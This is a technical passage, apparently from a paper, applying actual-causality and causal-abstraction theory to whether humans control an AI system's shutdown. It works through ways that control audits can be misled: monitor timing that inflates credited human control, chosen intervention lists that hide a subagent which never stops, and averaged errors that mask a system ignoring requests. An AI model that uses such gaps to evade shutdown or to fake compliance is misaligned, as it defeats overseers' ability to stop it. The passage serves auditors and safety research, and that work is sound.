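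A modeler can test whether the human's request is a cause of the shutdown by putting N in W and setting it to 1, as if the monitor had stayed silent. The system then runs if H=1, which satisfies (a). It stops if H=0, whether N is 1 or has its actual value of 0, which satisfies (b). The request is therefore a cause, and the monitor's order is too, by the same argument. Halpern and Pearl reach the same conclusion about two arsonists who each drop a match that would have burned down the forest by itself. Each reviewer's vote in a unanimous committee of three is also a cause of the decision, since a modeler can suppose that one of the others voted differently.

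The definition can count too many people as causes. Halpern (2018), in *Appropriate Causal Models and the Stability of Causation*, discusses an example by Jonathan Livengood in which 17 people vote for one candidate and 2 for another. Only the 17 are causes of the victory. But if the ballot lists a third candidate, for whom nobody votes, all 19 become causes. To see why, suppose 8 of the winner's supporters had voted for the third candidate, making the result 9, 2 and 8. If one of the second candidate's 2 supporters had then also voted for the third, the winner would only have tied. So if a committee could vote to shut a system down, run it or pause it, members who voted to run it could count as causes of its shutdown.

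Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, restricts the definition so that the modeler may freeze variables in W only at their actual values. Since the monitor actually ordered a stop, the human's order is no longer a cause by itself. Each order is only part of the cause, which is the combination of H=0 and N=0. If the system stopped only when both ordered it, each order would be a cause by itself, and Halpern considers it an advantage that the new definition distinguishes the two cases. Recent work still differs. *Difference-Making without Making a Difference* (2026) treats it as intuitive that each of two such events is a cause by itself, while *Causality Without Causal Models* (2025) adopts the modified definition and defends freezing variables to isolate the effect along one causal path.

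### Whose signal took effect first

The three-variable model treats the human and the monitor identically. Suppose the monitor's signal arrived half a second before the human's, so the system was already off when the human's arrived. The modeler can add a variable EN for whether the monitor's signal took effect and a variable EH for whether the human's did:

- EN = 1 if N = 0, and EN = 0 otherwise
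- EH = 1 if H = 0 and EN = 0, and EH = 0 otherwise
- S = 0 if EN = 1 or EH = 1, and S = 1 otherwise

Here EN=1 and EH=0. The monitor's order is still a cause, because without the human's request, the system would have stopped only if the monitor ordered it to. But the human's request is no longer a cause. H affects S only through EH, and only when the monitor's signal has no effect. The modeler therefore has to suppose that the monitor's signal had no effect, and the system then runs if H=1 and stops if H=0. However, part (b) requires the system to stop even if EH returns to its actual value of 0. Neither signal would then have any effect and the system would run, so the request fails part (b). The modified definition gives the same result.

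The example has the same structure as a story by the philosopher Ned Hall. Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle. Suzy's rock arrives first and shatters it, but Billy's would have shattered it otherwise. Most people consider Suzy's throw the cause. Under Halpern and Pearl's definition, however, both throws count as causes if the model has variables only for the throws and the bottle. Halpern and Pearl therefore add variables for whether Suzy's rock hits the bottle and whether Billy's rock hits it while it is intact. With these variables, only Suzy's throw is a cause.

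Halpern and Pearl conclude that a model can single out one of two rival causes only if it has a variable whose value depends on which one was the cause. They compare this to evidence in court, where the side on which a bullet entered may show who fired the fatal shot. They also consider giving the bottle three values (intact, shattered by Suzy and shattered by Billy), but write that this "borders on cheating" because it builds in the answer. A log with a "stopped by" field also builds in the answer. Their other model, which records what happens at each moment, identifies Suzy's throw as the cause without a variable for whose rock hit. Likewise, timestamps for the two orders and for the system's state would be enough to identify the monitor as the cause.

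Halpern and Hitchcock's intuition is that added variables change which events count as causes only if they change the pattern of paths in the graph. Adding a small brush fire between a dropped match and a forest fire leaves the same two paths to the forest fire, one from the match and one from lightning, and both remain causes. The variables for the rocks' hits, however, create a third path, from Suzy's throw through both hits to the bottle. In the shutdown example, a variable for a relay between the human's button and the system would not change the verdicts. EN and EH matter because they add a path from N through EN and EH to S, by which the monitor's order prevents the human's from taking effect.

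### Choosing who gets the credit

Adding variables can also single out one cause when nothing is known about timing. Halpern (2015) shows this for a forest fire, and the same method works here. Suppose we add a variable K to the original H, N and S, where K is 1 if the human orders a stop and the monitor does not. The equation for S becomes S = 0 if N = 0 or K = 1. Since both ordered a stop, K is 0. The human can affect S only through K, so the earlier argument applies and only the monitor's order is a cause. If K is instead 1 when the monitor orders a stop and the human does not, and the equation for S is changed to match, only the human's order is a cause.

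Halpern regards this as an advantage, because including a variable indicates that the modeler cares about the distinction it draws. That is reasonable when explaining an event to someone with known interests, but less reassuring in a dispute, where the monitor's manufacturer and the human's employer could each build an accurate model that credits their own side. *Actual causality in fault trees* (2026) reports a comparable result for models of equipment failure. In its example, one event is no longer an actual cause once the model includes a variable for whether two existing conditions both hold, although the models with and without that variable are logically equivalent.

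The table lists the causes of the shutdown when both the human and the monitor order it.

| Variables added to H, N and S | But-for test | Halpern-Pearl definition | Modified definition | Probability of S=0 under do(H=0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | neither | each | only the two together | 1 |
| Whose signal took effect (monitor first) | neither | monitor | monitor | 1 |
| Whose signal took effect (human first) | neither | human | human | 1 |
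| Whether the human acted alone | neither | monitor | monitor | 1 |
| Whether the monitor acted alone | neither | human | human | 1 |
| Whether the human acted alone, the monitor acted alone, or both acted | neither | each | each | 1 |

### Verdicts that keep changing

Halpern and Hitchcock asked whether the verdict could keep changing as a modeler added variables. If it could, a lawyer could object to a case that relied on any one model. Halpern proves that the verdict can keep changing, even if the added variables are consistent with the original model. He calls the larger model a conservative extension if it has the same outside factors and every intervention on the original variables has the same effect on them as in the original model. All the models in the table are conservative extensions of the one in its first row.

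His proof uses abstract variables, but the same construction works with the parts of a shutdown system.

1. Suppose the monitor always stops the system. The model contains only H and S, and S=0 whatever H is. The human requests a stop, but the request is not a cause of the shutdown.
2. Add B for the monitor's battery, which is charged (B=1). The system runs only if the battery is flat and the human makes no request. The request is now a cause, because it would have made the difference with a flat battery.
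3. Add G for the battery gauge, with G=B. The system runs if H=1 and both B and G are 0. Because of a fault, it also runs if H=0 and the gauge disagrees with the battery. The request is no longer a cause. To make it matter, a modeler has to suppose a flat battery, and part (b) then includes a case in which B and G disagree and the system runs despite the request.
4. Add a fuse, which is intact. The system also runs if the fuse has blown and the human makes no request. The request is a cause again, until the modeler adds an indicator light for the fuse that works like the gauge.

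This can continue forever, with each model a conservative extension of the one before and the answer alternating between no and yes. Halpern calls the result "somewhat disconcerting" but doubts that it matters much in practice. He argues that most details people overlook are irrelevant except in highly abnormal circumstances, such as the flat battery in step 2.

To make this precise, he uses a version of the definition that takes normality into account. Halpern and Hitchcock explain why the equations alone are not enough with an example in which a bodyguard puts an antidote in someone's coffee, but nobody has poisoned it, and the person survives. Survival requires either no poison or an antidote, so the equations have the same form as those for the human and the monitor. Yet few people would call the antidote a cause of survival. One explanation is that poisoning is abnormal, so people do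 not consider what would have happened if the coffee had been poisoned.

In Halpern's version, a world is a complete list of values for the endogenous variables, and an ordering specifies which worlds are at least as normal as which others. The altered world in part (a) counts only if it is at least as normal as the actual one. Suppose that a single event is not a cause in some model and context. Halpern proves that it is not a cause in a larger model either, under three assumptions:

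- The larger model is a conservative extension of the smaller one.
- When the modeler sets only original variables, the resulting world is at least as normal as the actual one in the larger model exactly when it was in the smaller model.
- A world in which an added variable departs from its equation, given the actual context, is never at least as normal as the actual world.

The proof covers the altered worlds that could make the event a cause in the larger model. If the added variables follow their equations in such a world, the smaller model can produce the same result. If they violate their equations, the world is too abnormal to count. The answer can therefore change from yes to no, as it does for the human when the model includes the monitor's earlier signal, but it cannot change back. Step 2 above violates the third assumption unless a flat battery counts as less normal than a charged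 one, in which case the request never becomes a cause.

Combinations of events are slightly less stable. As variables are added, a combination can become a cause and then stop being one, but once it stops, it can't become a cause again. In Halpern's example, two scanners record a vote. At first, the pair of readings is not a cause because one reading is a cause by itself, so the pair is not minimal. After one variable is added, that reading is no longer a cause by itself and the pair becomes a cause. After another is added, the pair is no longer a cause.

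Halpern acknowledges that the third assumption is strong. It amounts to assuming that the added variables had normal values on that occasion. This is plausible for details that nobody noticed, but investigators often add a variable because something went wrong with it. If the battery was flat, a charged battery would have been more normal, so the theorem would not apply.

Under the modified definition, changes for single events go in the opposite direction, even without any ordering of worlds. A single event that is a cause remains one in every conservative extension, because freezing the same original variables has the same effect as before. But an event that is not a cause can become one, like the monitor's order in the second row of the table. A modeler can therefore give credit for very weak reasons. For example, even if the monitor's signal came first, the modeler can add a variable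 for whether the system stopped without a human request. If the modeler freezes this variable at its actual value of 0 and removes the request, the system has to run, so the request becomes a cause.

### Causing a shutdown and being able to cause one

Obedience, by contrast, is stable. The last column of the table is always 1 because do(H=0) stops the system in every context, whatever the monitor does and whoever acts first. Halpern also proves that a conservative extension preserves every statement about how interventions on the original variables affect those variables. Obedience is such a statement, so adding variables in this way cannot change it. The but-for test is stable for the same reason. Vigilance has no such guarantee because it depends on the parents of H, which an added variable can change.

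A human can cause a shutdown without having reliable control. Suppose the monitor does not act and the stop button works on a random half of days. If the human presses it on a day when it works, the press causes the shutdown under every definition in the table, but the probability of shutdown under do(H=0) is only 1/2. Conversely, a human whose request always works may cause few shutdowns because the monitor usually stops the system first.

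A company that measured control by counting the shutdowns that humans caused could therefore have an incentive to use a slower monitor. Suppose its log contains 100 shutdowns. The human and the monitor both ordered 90 of them, and the human alone ordered the other 10. If the monitor's signal always arrived first, a model with the timing variables would count the human as the cause of only 10. With a slower monitor whose signal always arrived second, it would count the human as the cause of all 100. Measured human control would be ten times higher with the slower monitor, even though the system obeyed shutdown orders equally well in both cases.

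Knowing who caused each shutdown is still useful for judging what the log is evidence of. When the monitor's signal arrived first, the system would have stopped even if somebody had cut the cable to the human's button. Only the 10 shutdowns that the human alone ordered show that the button worked. An auditor who wants evidence that the system obeys the human should therefore look for cases where only the human ordered a shutdown, or switch the monitor off in a safe test.

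A system that always stops, whatever the human says, also satisfies obedience. To detect such a system, a modeler has to consider do(H=1) as well as do(H=0). Suppose the monitor orders a stop 20% of the time, regardless of what the human does. The probability of shutdown is then 1 under do(H=0) and 0.2 under do(H=1), so the human's decision determines the outcome 80% of the time. If the monitor always orders a stop, both probabilities are 1 and the human's decision never affects the outcome.

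A definition could require a large difference between these two probabilities, but it would penalise a monitor for stopping the system in an emergency the human had missed. This requirement may be appropriate if control means deciding whether the system runs, but it is too strict if control means being able to shut it down.

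## When control in a coarse causal model carries over to the detailed system

An auditor who shows that a system obeys in a coarse model usually wants to conclude that the system itself obeys. Halpern's conservative extensions justify this conclusion when the fine model only adds variables to the coarse one. But most coarse models also merge variables or values, so a request in the coarse model is a different intervention from any request in the fine one. Whether obedience carries over then depends on how closely the two models match. Researchers have defined several kinds of match, each stricter than the last.

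### Exact and uniform transformations

Besides the coarsening map τ, these definitions use a map ω from interventions on the fine model to interventions on the coarse one. The modeler also lists which interventions each model permits, and the list may include doing nothing. Rubenstein and colleagues call the coarse model an exact transformation of the fine one if three conditions hold. First, for every permitted fine intervention, intervening in the fine model and then applying τ gives the same probabilities as translating the intervention with ω and carrying it out in the coarse model. Second, every permitted coarse intervention is the translation of some fine one. Third, if one fine intervention includes another, its translation includes the other's translation.

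Exact transformation can hold even between unrelated models. *Abstracting Causal Models* (Beckers and Halpern, 2018) gives an example in which two such models are exact transformations of each other, because the only permitted intervention is to do nothing and each model has only one context with positive probability. Something similar can happen with shutdown. Suppose a system never stops and nobody in its deployment ever asks it to, so H and S are always 1. A coarse model with S = H gives the same probabilities if H is always 1 there too. If doing nothing is the only permitted intervention, this obedient model is an exact transformation of a system that would ignore any request.

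Beckers and Halpern therefore define a uniform transformation, in which for every probability distribution over the fine model's contexts, some distribution over the coarse model's contexts must make the match exact. The system that never stops now fails this test, because if requests have positive probability, the fine model sometimes reaches H=0 and S=1, which the coarse model with S = H cannot produce.

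Write M(u, i) for the state that the fine model reaches in context u under intervention i, and M*(u*, j) for the state that the coarse model reaches in context u* under intervention j. Beckers and Halpern prove that a coarse model is a uniform transformation exactly when there is a map σ from fine contexts to coarse contexts such that, for every fine context u and every permitted fine intervention i,

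τ(M(u, i)) = M*(σ(u), ω(i)).

One direction of the proof assumes that the permitted interventions are countable. The proof assigns probability 1 to one fine context. Every permitted intervention then has a deterministic result, and the coarse model must have a single context that reproduces all of these results.

### A request combined with a pulled plug

A uniform transformation can still connect a model in which requests are obeyed to a system in which they are not. Beckers and Halpern show this with two yes-or-no variables, which can be read as a request H and a shutdown variable S. The outside factors U1 and U2 are each 0 or 1.

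- In the obedient model, H = U1 and S = H. The permitted interventions are do(H=0) and do(H=1).
- In the independent model, H = U1 and S = U2. The permitted interventions are do(H=0, S=0) and do(H=1, S=1).

Let τ leave every state as it is, and let ω translate do(H=0, S=0) into do(H=0) and do(H=1, S=1) into do(H=1). Both models then reach the same state under matching interventions in every context. The obedient model is a uniform transformation of the independent one, and reversing ω shows that the independent model is also a uniform transformation of the obedient one. But in the independent model, a request has no effect. If U2 is a fair coin, P(S=0 | do(H=0)) is 1/2 in the independent model and 1 in the obedient model.

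The fault lies in ω, which maps "somebody asks for shutdown and the plug is pulled" to "somebody asks for shutdown". A tester who always did both at once, and recorded only the request, would make the same mistake. Neither list of interventions includes doing nothing. Including it would have exposed the problem in the direction that matters here, because without any intervention the independent model sometimes has H=0 and S=1, which never happens in the obedient model.

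For a τ-abstraction, Beckers and Halpern no longer let the modeler choose ω. They derive it from τ as follows.

1. Take all the fine states in which the intervened variables have the values that the intervention gives them.
2. Apply τ to each of these states.
3. If the results are exactly the coarse states in which certain coarse variables have certain values, the translation is the intervention that sets those variables to those values. Otherwise the fine intervention has no translation.

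In the example, τ changes nothing, so do(H=0, S=0) translates into itself. The coarse list can include do(H=0) only if the fine list does too, in which case the models disagree in every context with U2=1. More generally, a fine intervention translates into do(H=0) only if it fixes the request at 0 and leaves every value of S possible. A fine intervention that includes pulling the plug therefore cannot realise do(H=0).

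In a τ-abstraction, every coarse state and every coarse context must also have at least one fine counterpart. This excludes coarse models that are more detailed than the fine one. Beckers and Halpern describe such a model, which has an extra switch, and τ maps every fine state to a coarse state where the switch is on. When the switch is off, the other variables behave arbitrarily, and nothing in the fine model corresponds to that behavior.

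### Choosing interventions that hide a subagent

The modeler still chooses the list of permitted interventions. In the earlier chatbot example, the main process follows the request (S1 = H), the subagent always runs (S2 = 1), and S is 1 if either is running. Suppose every permitted intervention switches the subagent off. The intervention do(H=0, S2=0) translates into do(H=0), because the main process could still be on or off, so S could still be 1 or 0. For the same reason, do(S2=0) translates into no intervention.

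With the subagent off, S always equals H, so the coarse model S = H is a τ-abstraction of this system, and its list can contain every possible coarse intervention. The coarse model is fully obedient, but in practice nobody switches the subagent off and the system never shuts down. Beckers and Halpern give an abstract example with the same structure, in which a coarse model qualifies only because every permitted intervention holds one of the fine variables at 0.

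Strong abstraction also removes this choice. The fine list must contain every intervention that has a translation, including doing nothing, and the coarse list must contain every coarse intervention. For the chatbot, doing nothing and do(S2=0) both translate into no intervention. But when H=0, S is 1 if nothing is done and 0 under do(S2=0). No coarse model can produce both values in the same context, so a strong abstraction cannot use S. It can instead use the number of programs running. If S2=0, that number can be 0 or 1 but not 2, so do(S2=0) has no translation. A model in which the number equals H + 1 is therefore a strong abstraction.

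Constructive abstraction is stricter still. The modeler must sort the fine variables into non-overlapping groups and calculate each coarse variable from its own group, ignoring at most one leftover group. Beckers and Halpern conjecture that strong abstractions always have this form, apart from technical exceptions. They expect constructive abstraction to be the most useful kind in practice.

However, strong abstraction may be too strict for many control questions. If a modeler drops the decision O from the respect-and-obey chatbot, where O = H and S = O, the intervention do(O=1) translates into no intervention, even though it keeps the system running after a request to stop. The coarse model S = H therefore isn't a strong abstraction, and neither is any other model that drops a variable with effects on the others. This seems to conflict with Beckers and Halpern's remark that all the examples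 in Rubenstein and colleagues are constructive abstractions, since those examples include dropped variables. For control, a τ-abstraction may be a more practical standard, provided that the modeler publishes a list of permitted interventions that includes both the plain request and doing nothing.

### The transfer result

Suppose a coarse model is a τ-abstraction of a fine one, and do(H=0) is one of the interventions permitted in the coarse model. If do(H=0) results in S=0 in every context of the coarse model, then every permitted fine intervention that realises do(H=0) results, in every fine context, in a state that τ maps to a coarse state with S=0.

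The proof takes three steps.

1. Let i be a permitted realisation, so that ω(i) is do(H=0), and let u be any fine context.
2. The equation for matching models gives τ(M(u, i)) = M*(σ(u), do(H=0)).
3. By assumption, the coarse state on the right has S=0. The fine state M(u, i) is therefore one that τ sends to S=0.

The converse also holds, and it needs only one realisation. Suppose some permitted realisation i leads to a state that counts as S=0 in every fine context. Every coarse context u* has a fine counterpart u with σ(u) = u*, so the same equation gives M*(u*, do(H=0)) = τ(M(u, i)), which has S=0. The coarse model is therefore obedient in every context.

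Together, the two results imply that if one permitted way of asking works in every context, every permitted way does. So do(H=0) cannot be an ambiguous intervention in a τ-abstraction. The chatbot with a working stop button and a broken microphone has no τ-abstraction that permits both button and spoken requests and maps both to H=0.

Leaving speech off the list doesn't necessarily help. Suppose the list includes doing nothing, and the person speaks in some context. The fine model then has a state in that context that counts as H=0 and S=1. But pressing the button in the same context gives S=0, so the coarse equation for S would have to give two results for H=0. The match holds only if nobody ever speaks, and the transfer result then covers only the button.

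Probabilities carry over too. If the coarse contexts get their probabilities from the fine ones through σ, the probability of S=0 under do(H=0) in the coarse model equals the probability of shutdown under each permitted realisation in the detailed model. If the coarse probability is 0.9, shutdown has probability 0.9 for every permitted way of asking, not just on average. Caution also carries over if do(S=0) is on the coarse list and τ does not merge values of U. If τ rounded losses of 10 and 1 to the same value, the two models could give different expected utilities.

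The forward half of the proof uses only the matching equation, so it also holds for uniform transformations. In the example with the pulled plug, it correctly implies that do(H=0, S=0) leads to S=0, but that is true of any system, whether or not it obeys. Deriving ω from τ ensures that the realisations in the result are actual requests.

### Testing the committee

The majority-vote committee shows how strict these definitions are. The fine model has a variable for each of the three votes, and the coarse model has only the majority decision H, with S = H.

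Setting V1 to 0 leaves both majorities possible, because the other two reviewers could still both vote 0 or both vote 1, so do(V1=0) translates into no intervention in the coarse model. But suppose the votes are 1, 0 and 1. Without an intervention, the majority is 1 and the system runs, whereas setting V1 to 0 makes the majority 0 and stops the system. The coarse model would have to give both results in the same context with no intervention, so it is not a strong abstraction.

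Beckers and Halpern find the same defect in a model from physics. The fine variables are an object's velocity, height and mass, and the coarse ones are its kinetic and potential energy. Setting the mass changes both energies, but it translates into no intervention on them because every combination of energies remains possible. They suggest permitting only interventions that set all three fine variables.

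A similar restriction works for the committee. If the list leaves out vote interventions that do not settle the majority, the coarse model is a τ-abstraction, and do(H=0) has seven realisations that set only votes. Four of them set all three votes, and the other three set two votes to 0 and leave the third alone. All seven stop the system, as the transfer result implies.

A modeler who wants a strong abstraction can let N be the number of votes for shutdown, with S=0 if N is at least 2. After do(V1=0), N can be 1, 2 or 3 but not 0. An intervention on N would leave only one possible value, and no intervention would leave all four, so do(V1=0) has no translation. Only interventions on all three votes translate into interventions on N, and they always have the effect the coarse model predicts. N is therefore part of a strong abstraction, and in fact a constructive one.

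The model with N passes because it leaves out the effect of changing a single vote. An auditor who wants to know about both the first reviewer and the committee can keep V1 separate and count only the other two votes. The resulting model is also a constructive abstraction, and it gives the correct probability of shutdown under do(V1=0), which is 3/4 when the votes are independent and equally likely to go either way.

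| Coarse variables for the votes | Translation of do(V1=0) | Strong abstraction |
|---|---|---|
| Majority decision | no intervention | no |
| V1 only | do(V1=0) | no, because do(V2=0) becomes no intervention |
| Number of votes for shutdown | none | yes |
| V1, and the number of other votes for shutdown | do(V1=0) | yes |

The count also works if shutdown requires only one vote or all three. It no longer determines the outcome if the system follows a randomly chosen reviewer. If the draw has picked the first reviewer, the system stops when only the first reviewer votes for shutdown and runs when only the second does, but N is 1 in both cases. If the draw is fair and independent of the votes, each case stops the system with probability 1/3, so the coarse model is still an exact transformation. It is not a uniform one, because the match depends on the draw's probabilities. The count is enough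 to predict how often the system will stop, but not to advise a reviewer who has seen the draw.

### Why vigilance does not carry over

Vigilance depends on the parents of H, and none of these definitions requires the coarse model to preserve them. Suppose one plan in five is bad, and the person gets an honest report of whether each plan is bad. The person lets the system run every time, but adds a written complaint when the plan is reported as bad. Complaints don't affect what the system does. In the fine model, the person's response can be "run", "run with a complaint" or "stop", and it depends on the report. Vigilance fails whenever the plan is reported as bad, which happens with probability 0.2.

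A modeler now merges "run" and "run with a complaint" into H=1. The two have the same effect on the system, so the result is a constructive abstraction. But H is always 1, so it doesn't depend on the report. If the modeler drops the report as an argument of H, the person counts as vigilant, like the one who ignored an honest report. Even the strictest definition of abstraction allows this, although the person noticed every bad plan and let it go ahead.

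*Aligning Graphical and Functional Causal Abstractions* (Schooltink and Zennaro, 2024) explains when edges can disappear. It uses cluster graphs, in which each node stands for a group of fine variables, and one group has an edge to another exactly when some variable in the first has an edge to some variable in the second. The paper proves that if the coarse model is correct for every intervention and merges no values, its graph must be the cluster graph. If the model does merge values, an edge in the coarse graph still implies one in the fine graph, but an edge in the fine graph may have no counterpart in the coarse one, as happens with the edge from the report to the complaint.

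Keeping all the values doesn't protect vigilance either. In the earlier example, a person reads a report that is always "good" and inspects 1% of plans at random. Q is the quality of the plan, R is the report and G is what the person saw of the plan. A cluster graph must put G in some group. Grouping it with S or U would create a cycle in the coarse graph, because G affects H, which affects S and then U. The other groupings give two different results.

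| What the modeler does with G | Parents of the group that contains H | Probability that vigilance fails |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps it separate | R and G | 0 |
| Groups it with R | R and G together | 0 |
| Groups it with Q | R, and Q and G together | 0.198 |
| Groups it with H | R and Q | 0.198 |
| Drops it | R and Q | 0.198 |

Dropping G requires extending the method. Schooltink and Zennaro show why with an example in which smoking and air pollution both cause tar deposits, and the tar causes lung cancer and shortness of breath. If nobody can measure the tar, a modeler could try grouping it with another variable. Grouping it with either cause means that one can no longer intervene on the causes separately. Grouping it with either symptom makes that symptom appear to cause the other. Their partial cluster graphs omit the tar, have an edge from each cause to each symptom, and mark the symptoms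 as sharing a hidden cause. By the same rule, a modeler who drops G must draw an edge from Q to H, because Q affects H through G. This edge gives H the extra parent that makes the inspecting person seem careless.

*Causal and Compositional Abstraction* (Lorenz and Tull, 2026) solves part of the problem with a newer definition, mechanism-level abstraction, which requires every coarse equation, and not only the effects of interventions, to correspond to a network of fine equations. For deterministic equations, this means that a fine variable must not belong to any coarse variable's group other than H's if it can influence H's group by a route that avoids the groups for H's parents. The model that merges complaints fails this test because the report influences the response but H has no parents. It passes if the modeler keeps the report as a parent of H, even though the coarse equation for H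 does not depend on it. Vigilance then fails with probability 0.2, as it should.

Under mechanism-level abstraction, the modeler can still drop G, or merge "good" and "bad" reports into the single value "a report arrived". After this merger, the complaining person again counts as vigilant. Lorenz and Tull leave open whether all constructive abstractions of practical interest are also mechanism-level.

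### Changes of mind and other policies

Non-obstruction involves soft interventions on H and U. But the definitions from exact transformation to constructive abstraction, as Beckers and Halpern state them, compare only interventions that set variables to constants. In the example of the chatbot whose subagent keeps a harmless archive, a coarse model without S2 is a constructive abstraction until the person comes to object to the archive. Switching it off then raises the person's utility, which the coarse model cannot represent.

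A modeler could show that non-obstruction carries over by checking each listed change separately. Each changed coarse model would have to be a τ-abstraction of the corresponding changed fine model, and the abstraction would have to keep all values of U and permit both do(S=0) and no intervention. The two expected utilities that non-obstruction compares would then be the same in both models. The theorem about all changes that preserve vigilance would not carry over so easily, because a person can be vigilant in one model but not in the other. Schooltink and Zennaro cite work by Massidda and colleagues on causal abstraction with soft interventions, and Lorenz and Tull also allow interventions that do more than set constants.

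Claims about all policies raise another problem, because a τ-abstraction covers only one policy at a time. Suppose the chatbot can distinguish a button press, speech and silence, and can either stop or run in each case. It then has eight deterministic policies. A coarse model that merges the button press and speech has only four, because it omits the policies that respond differently to the two kinds of request.

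A coarse model can mislead a tester. Suppose the chatbot runs when nobody asks it to stop, and the tester sees it stop after one press of the button. Only one deterministic policy in the coarse model fits these facts, and it always obeys, but two fit in the fine model, and one of them ignores spoken requests. Likewise, proving that every policy in the coarse model has some property doesn't rule out the system learning a policy that the coarse model cannot describe.

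### Chains of models

Auditors may want to simplify a system in stages, for instance from code to processes and then to a single shutdown variable. Beckers and Halpern prove that composing two uniform transformations gives another uniform transformation. Lorenz and Tull use category theory to prove the corresponding result for a wider class of abstractions. So if each model in a chain matches the next, the transfer result applies between the first model and the last, but only for interventions that have a translation at every stage.

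The committee example shows that a chain of strong abstractions can end in a model that is not a strong abstraction of the original. The model with the vote count N is a strong abstraction of the model with three votes. The model with the majority decision H is a strong abstraction of the model with N, because every value of N settles the majority. Yet the majority model is not a strong abstraction of the model with three votes. The chain misses this failure because the first stage removes interventions on single votes from the list, so the second stage is not tested against them. The chain also covers only the four realisations of do(H=0) that set all three votes, and omits the three that set two.

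Definitions of constructive abstraction also differ. Lorenz and Tull's version compares only interventions that set every variable in a group. The majority decision passes that test because interventions on a single vote don't have to be translated into the coarse model. Whether the committee has a constructive abstraction therefore depends on which definition an auditor uses, and the auditor's report should name it.

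Lorenz and Tull also describe a weaker test, interchange abstraction, for cases where a modeler cannot try arbitrary values. The test sets variables only to values that the fine model produces for some input, as is common in research on neural networks. For shutdown, this brings back the problem of the system that nobody ever asks to stop. If no input leads to a request, the test never includes do(H=0), so a system that would disobey a request could pass with a coarse model in which it obeys.

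### Several models of different parts

Often nobody has a detailed model of the whole system. One team may understand the main process and another the subagent. Schooltink and Zennaro (2026) extend abstraction to this case in *Multi-Level Causal Embeddings*. An embedding matches a detailed model to part of a coarse one, and several embeddings can share the same coarse model. Their running example combines a model of hunters, deer and squirrels with a model of wolves, eagles, squirrels and two species of deer.

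Combining the models also lets researchers pool the data from each. In a simulation with 2,000 samples from one model and 4,000 from the other, Schooltink and Zennaro estimated the joint distribution of deer and squirrels. The error (Kullback–Leibler divergence) was 0.34 with one dataset, 0.77 with the other, and 0.22 with both. Teams with different logs of the same AI system could presumably benefit in the same way.

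But a coarse model can be consistent with every detailed model and still be wrong about the whole system. Schooltink and Zennaro point out that consistent embeddings do not always determine the coarse model's probabilities. Suppose one team finds that the main process stops with probability 0.9 under do(H=0), and another team finds the same for the subagent. The probability that both stop is 0.9 if they always fail to stop together, but only 0.8 if they never fail together. Neither team's model includes the other's program, so both values are consistent with what the teams know.

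Schooltink and Zennaro conjecture that the probabilities are unique if at least one embedding constrains every causal edge and every hidden common cause. The teams' models don't meet this condition because neither covers a shared cause of failure, such as a network fault that blocks both requests. The teams can still combine their results without knowing how the programs are related if each program stops with probability 1, because then both stop with probability 1. But if 100 programs each stop with probability 0.99, the probability that all of them stop could be anything from 0 to 0.99.

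## Coarse models that are only approximately right

A τ-abstraction has to agree with the fine model exactly, and few real models do. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) gives the example of the ideal gas law, which is inaccurate for real gases but still very useful for understanding and manipulating them. The paper therefore replaces exact agreement with a measure of how far two models disagree. An auditor can then ask how far the models can disagree before a claim about control no longer holds.

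### Measuring the disagreement

The modeler chooses a distance d between coarse states. The abstraction error in context u under intervention i is then the distance between the results of two routes, intervening first and then applying τ, or the reverse:

d(τ(M(u, i)), M*(σ(u), ω(i))).

Beckers and colleagues measure a coarse model's error by its largest error over all contexts and permitted interventions, using the map σ between contexts that makes this maximum smallest. An error of 0 means the coarse model is an exact τ-abstraction. They leave the choice of the distance function d to the modeler, and note that a researcher who doesn't care about a variable can give it no weight. For control, S needs a substantial weight, because otherwise a model could have a tiny error and still be wrong about every shutdown.

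When contexts have probabilities, Beckers and colleagues use the expected error over contexts instead of the largest error. Another version also averages over the detailed interventions that can implement each coarse intervention. In a thermostat model, an unlikely way of reaching the right temperature, such as superheating one corner of the room and freezing the rest, then adds little to the error.

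These choices make a large difference for the chatbot with a stop button and a microphone. The coarse model is S = H, and d is 1 if two states differ and 0 otherwise. Suppose the button fails in 1% of contexts, speech always fails, and 90% of requests use the button. The right-hand column describes the same chatbot after a repair that makes speech work whenever the button does.

| How the errors are combined | Broken microphone | Repaired microphone |
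|---|---|---|
| Worst context, worst intervention | 1 | 1 |
| Average over contexts, worst intervention | 1 | 0.01 |
| Average over contexts and ways of asking, worst coarse intervention | 0.109 | 0.01 |
| Average over everything, with do(H=0) and do(H=1) weighted equally | 0.0545 | 0.005 |

The last row is not one of the definitions in Beckers and colleagues, who always take the worst intervention. Averaging over interventions is dangerous here because obedience concerns only one of them. Suppose a coarse model permits 100 equally weighted interventions and predicts 99 of them perfectly. For the remaining one, do(H=0), it predicts that the system always stops, when in fact it never does. The mean error is 0.01, so the model looks 99% accurate, but its prediction about obedience is false.

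If the mean error over n equally weighted interventions is m, the error for do(H=0) can be as large as n × m, up to a maximum of 1. To guarantee an error of at most 0.01 for do(H=0) in a model with 100 interventions, an auditor would need a mean error of at most 0.0001. Measuring the error for do(H=0) directly is easier.

Averaging the error over contexts has a similar weakness, because many small errors can give the same average as a few large ones. Suppose one model is off by 1 about the human's utility in every context, while another is right in 99% of contexts and off by 100 in the rest. Both have an expected error of 1. Beckers and colleagues also define a measure that can distinguish them, the probability that the error reaches some threshold. With a threshold of 50, it is 0 for the first model and 0.01 for the second.

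They also prove that if τ calculates each coarse variable from its own group of fine variables, an approximate abstraction of one fine model is always an exact abstraction of another, with the same variables but different equations. For example, S = H is exactly right about a chatbot whose button and microphone both always work. An auditor can therefore interpret the error by asking whether people are using such a chatbot.

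### A bound on the probability of shutdown

An auditor can turn the error into a guarantee by using total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Let P be the distribution over coarse states that results from carrying out a request in the fine model and then applying τ. Let Q be the coarse model's own distribution after do(H=0), and suppose the total variation distance between P and Q is at most ε. Since S=0 is one of the events that the distance covers,

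|P(S=0) − Q(S=0)| ≤ ε, and therefore P(S=0) ≥ Q(S=0) − ε.

If the coarse model gives shutdown a probability of 1 and ε is 0.02, the probability of shutdown in the fine system is at least 0.98. It is exactly 0.98 if the whole discrepancy concerns shutdown, and 1 if the discrepancy concerns only something else, such as what the system writes in its log.

If d is 1 for any two different states, the expected error can serve as ε. It is then the probability that the two routes give different states, and no event's probability can differ between the routes by more than that. For the repaired chatbot, ε is 0.01, so a request stops it with probability at least 0.99. For the chatbot with the broken microphone, the error for speech is 1, so the lower bound is 0, which is correct.

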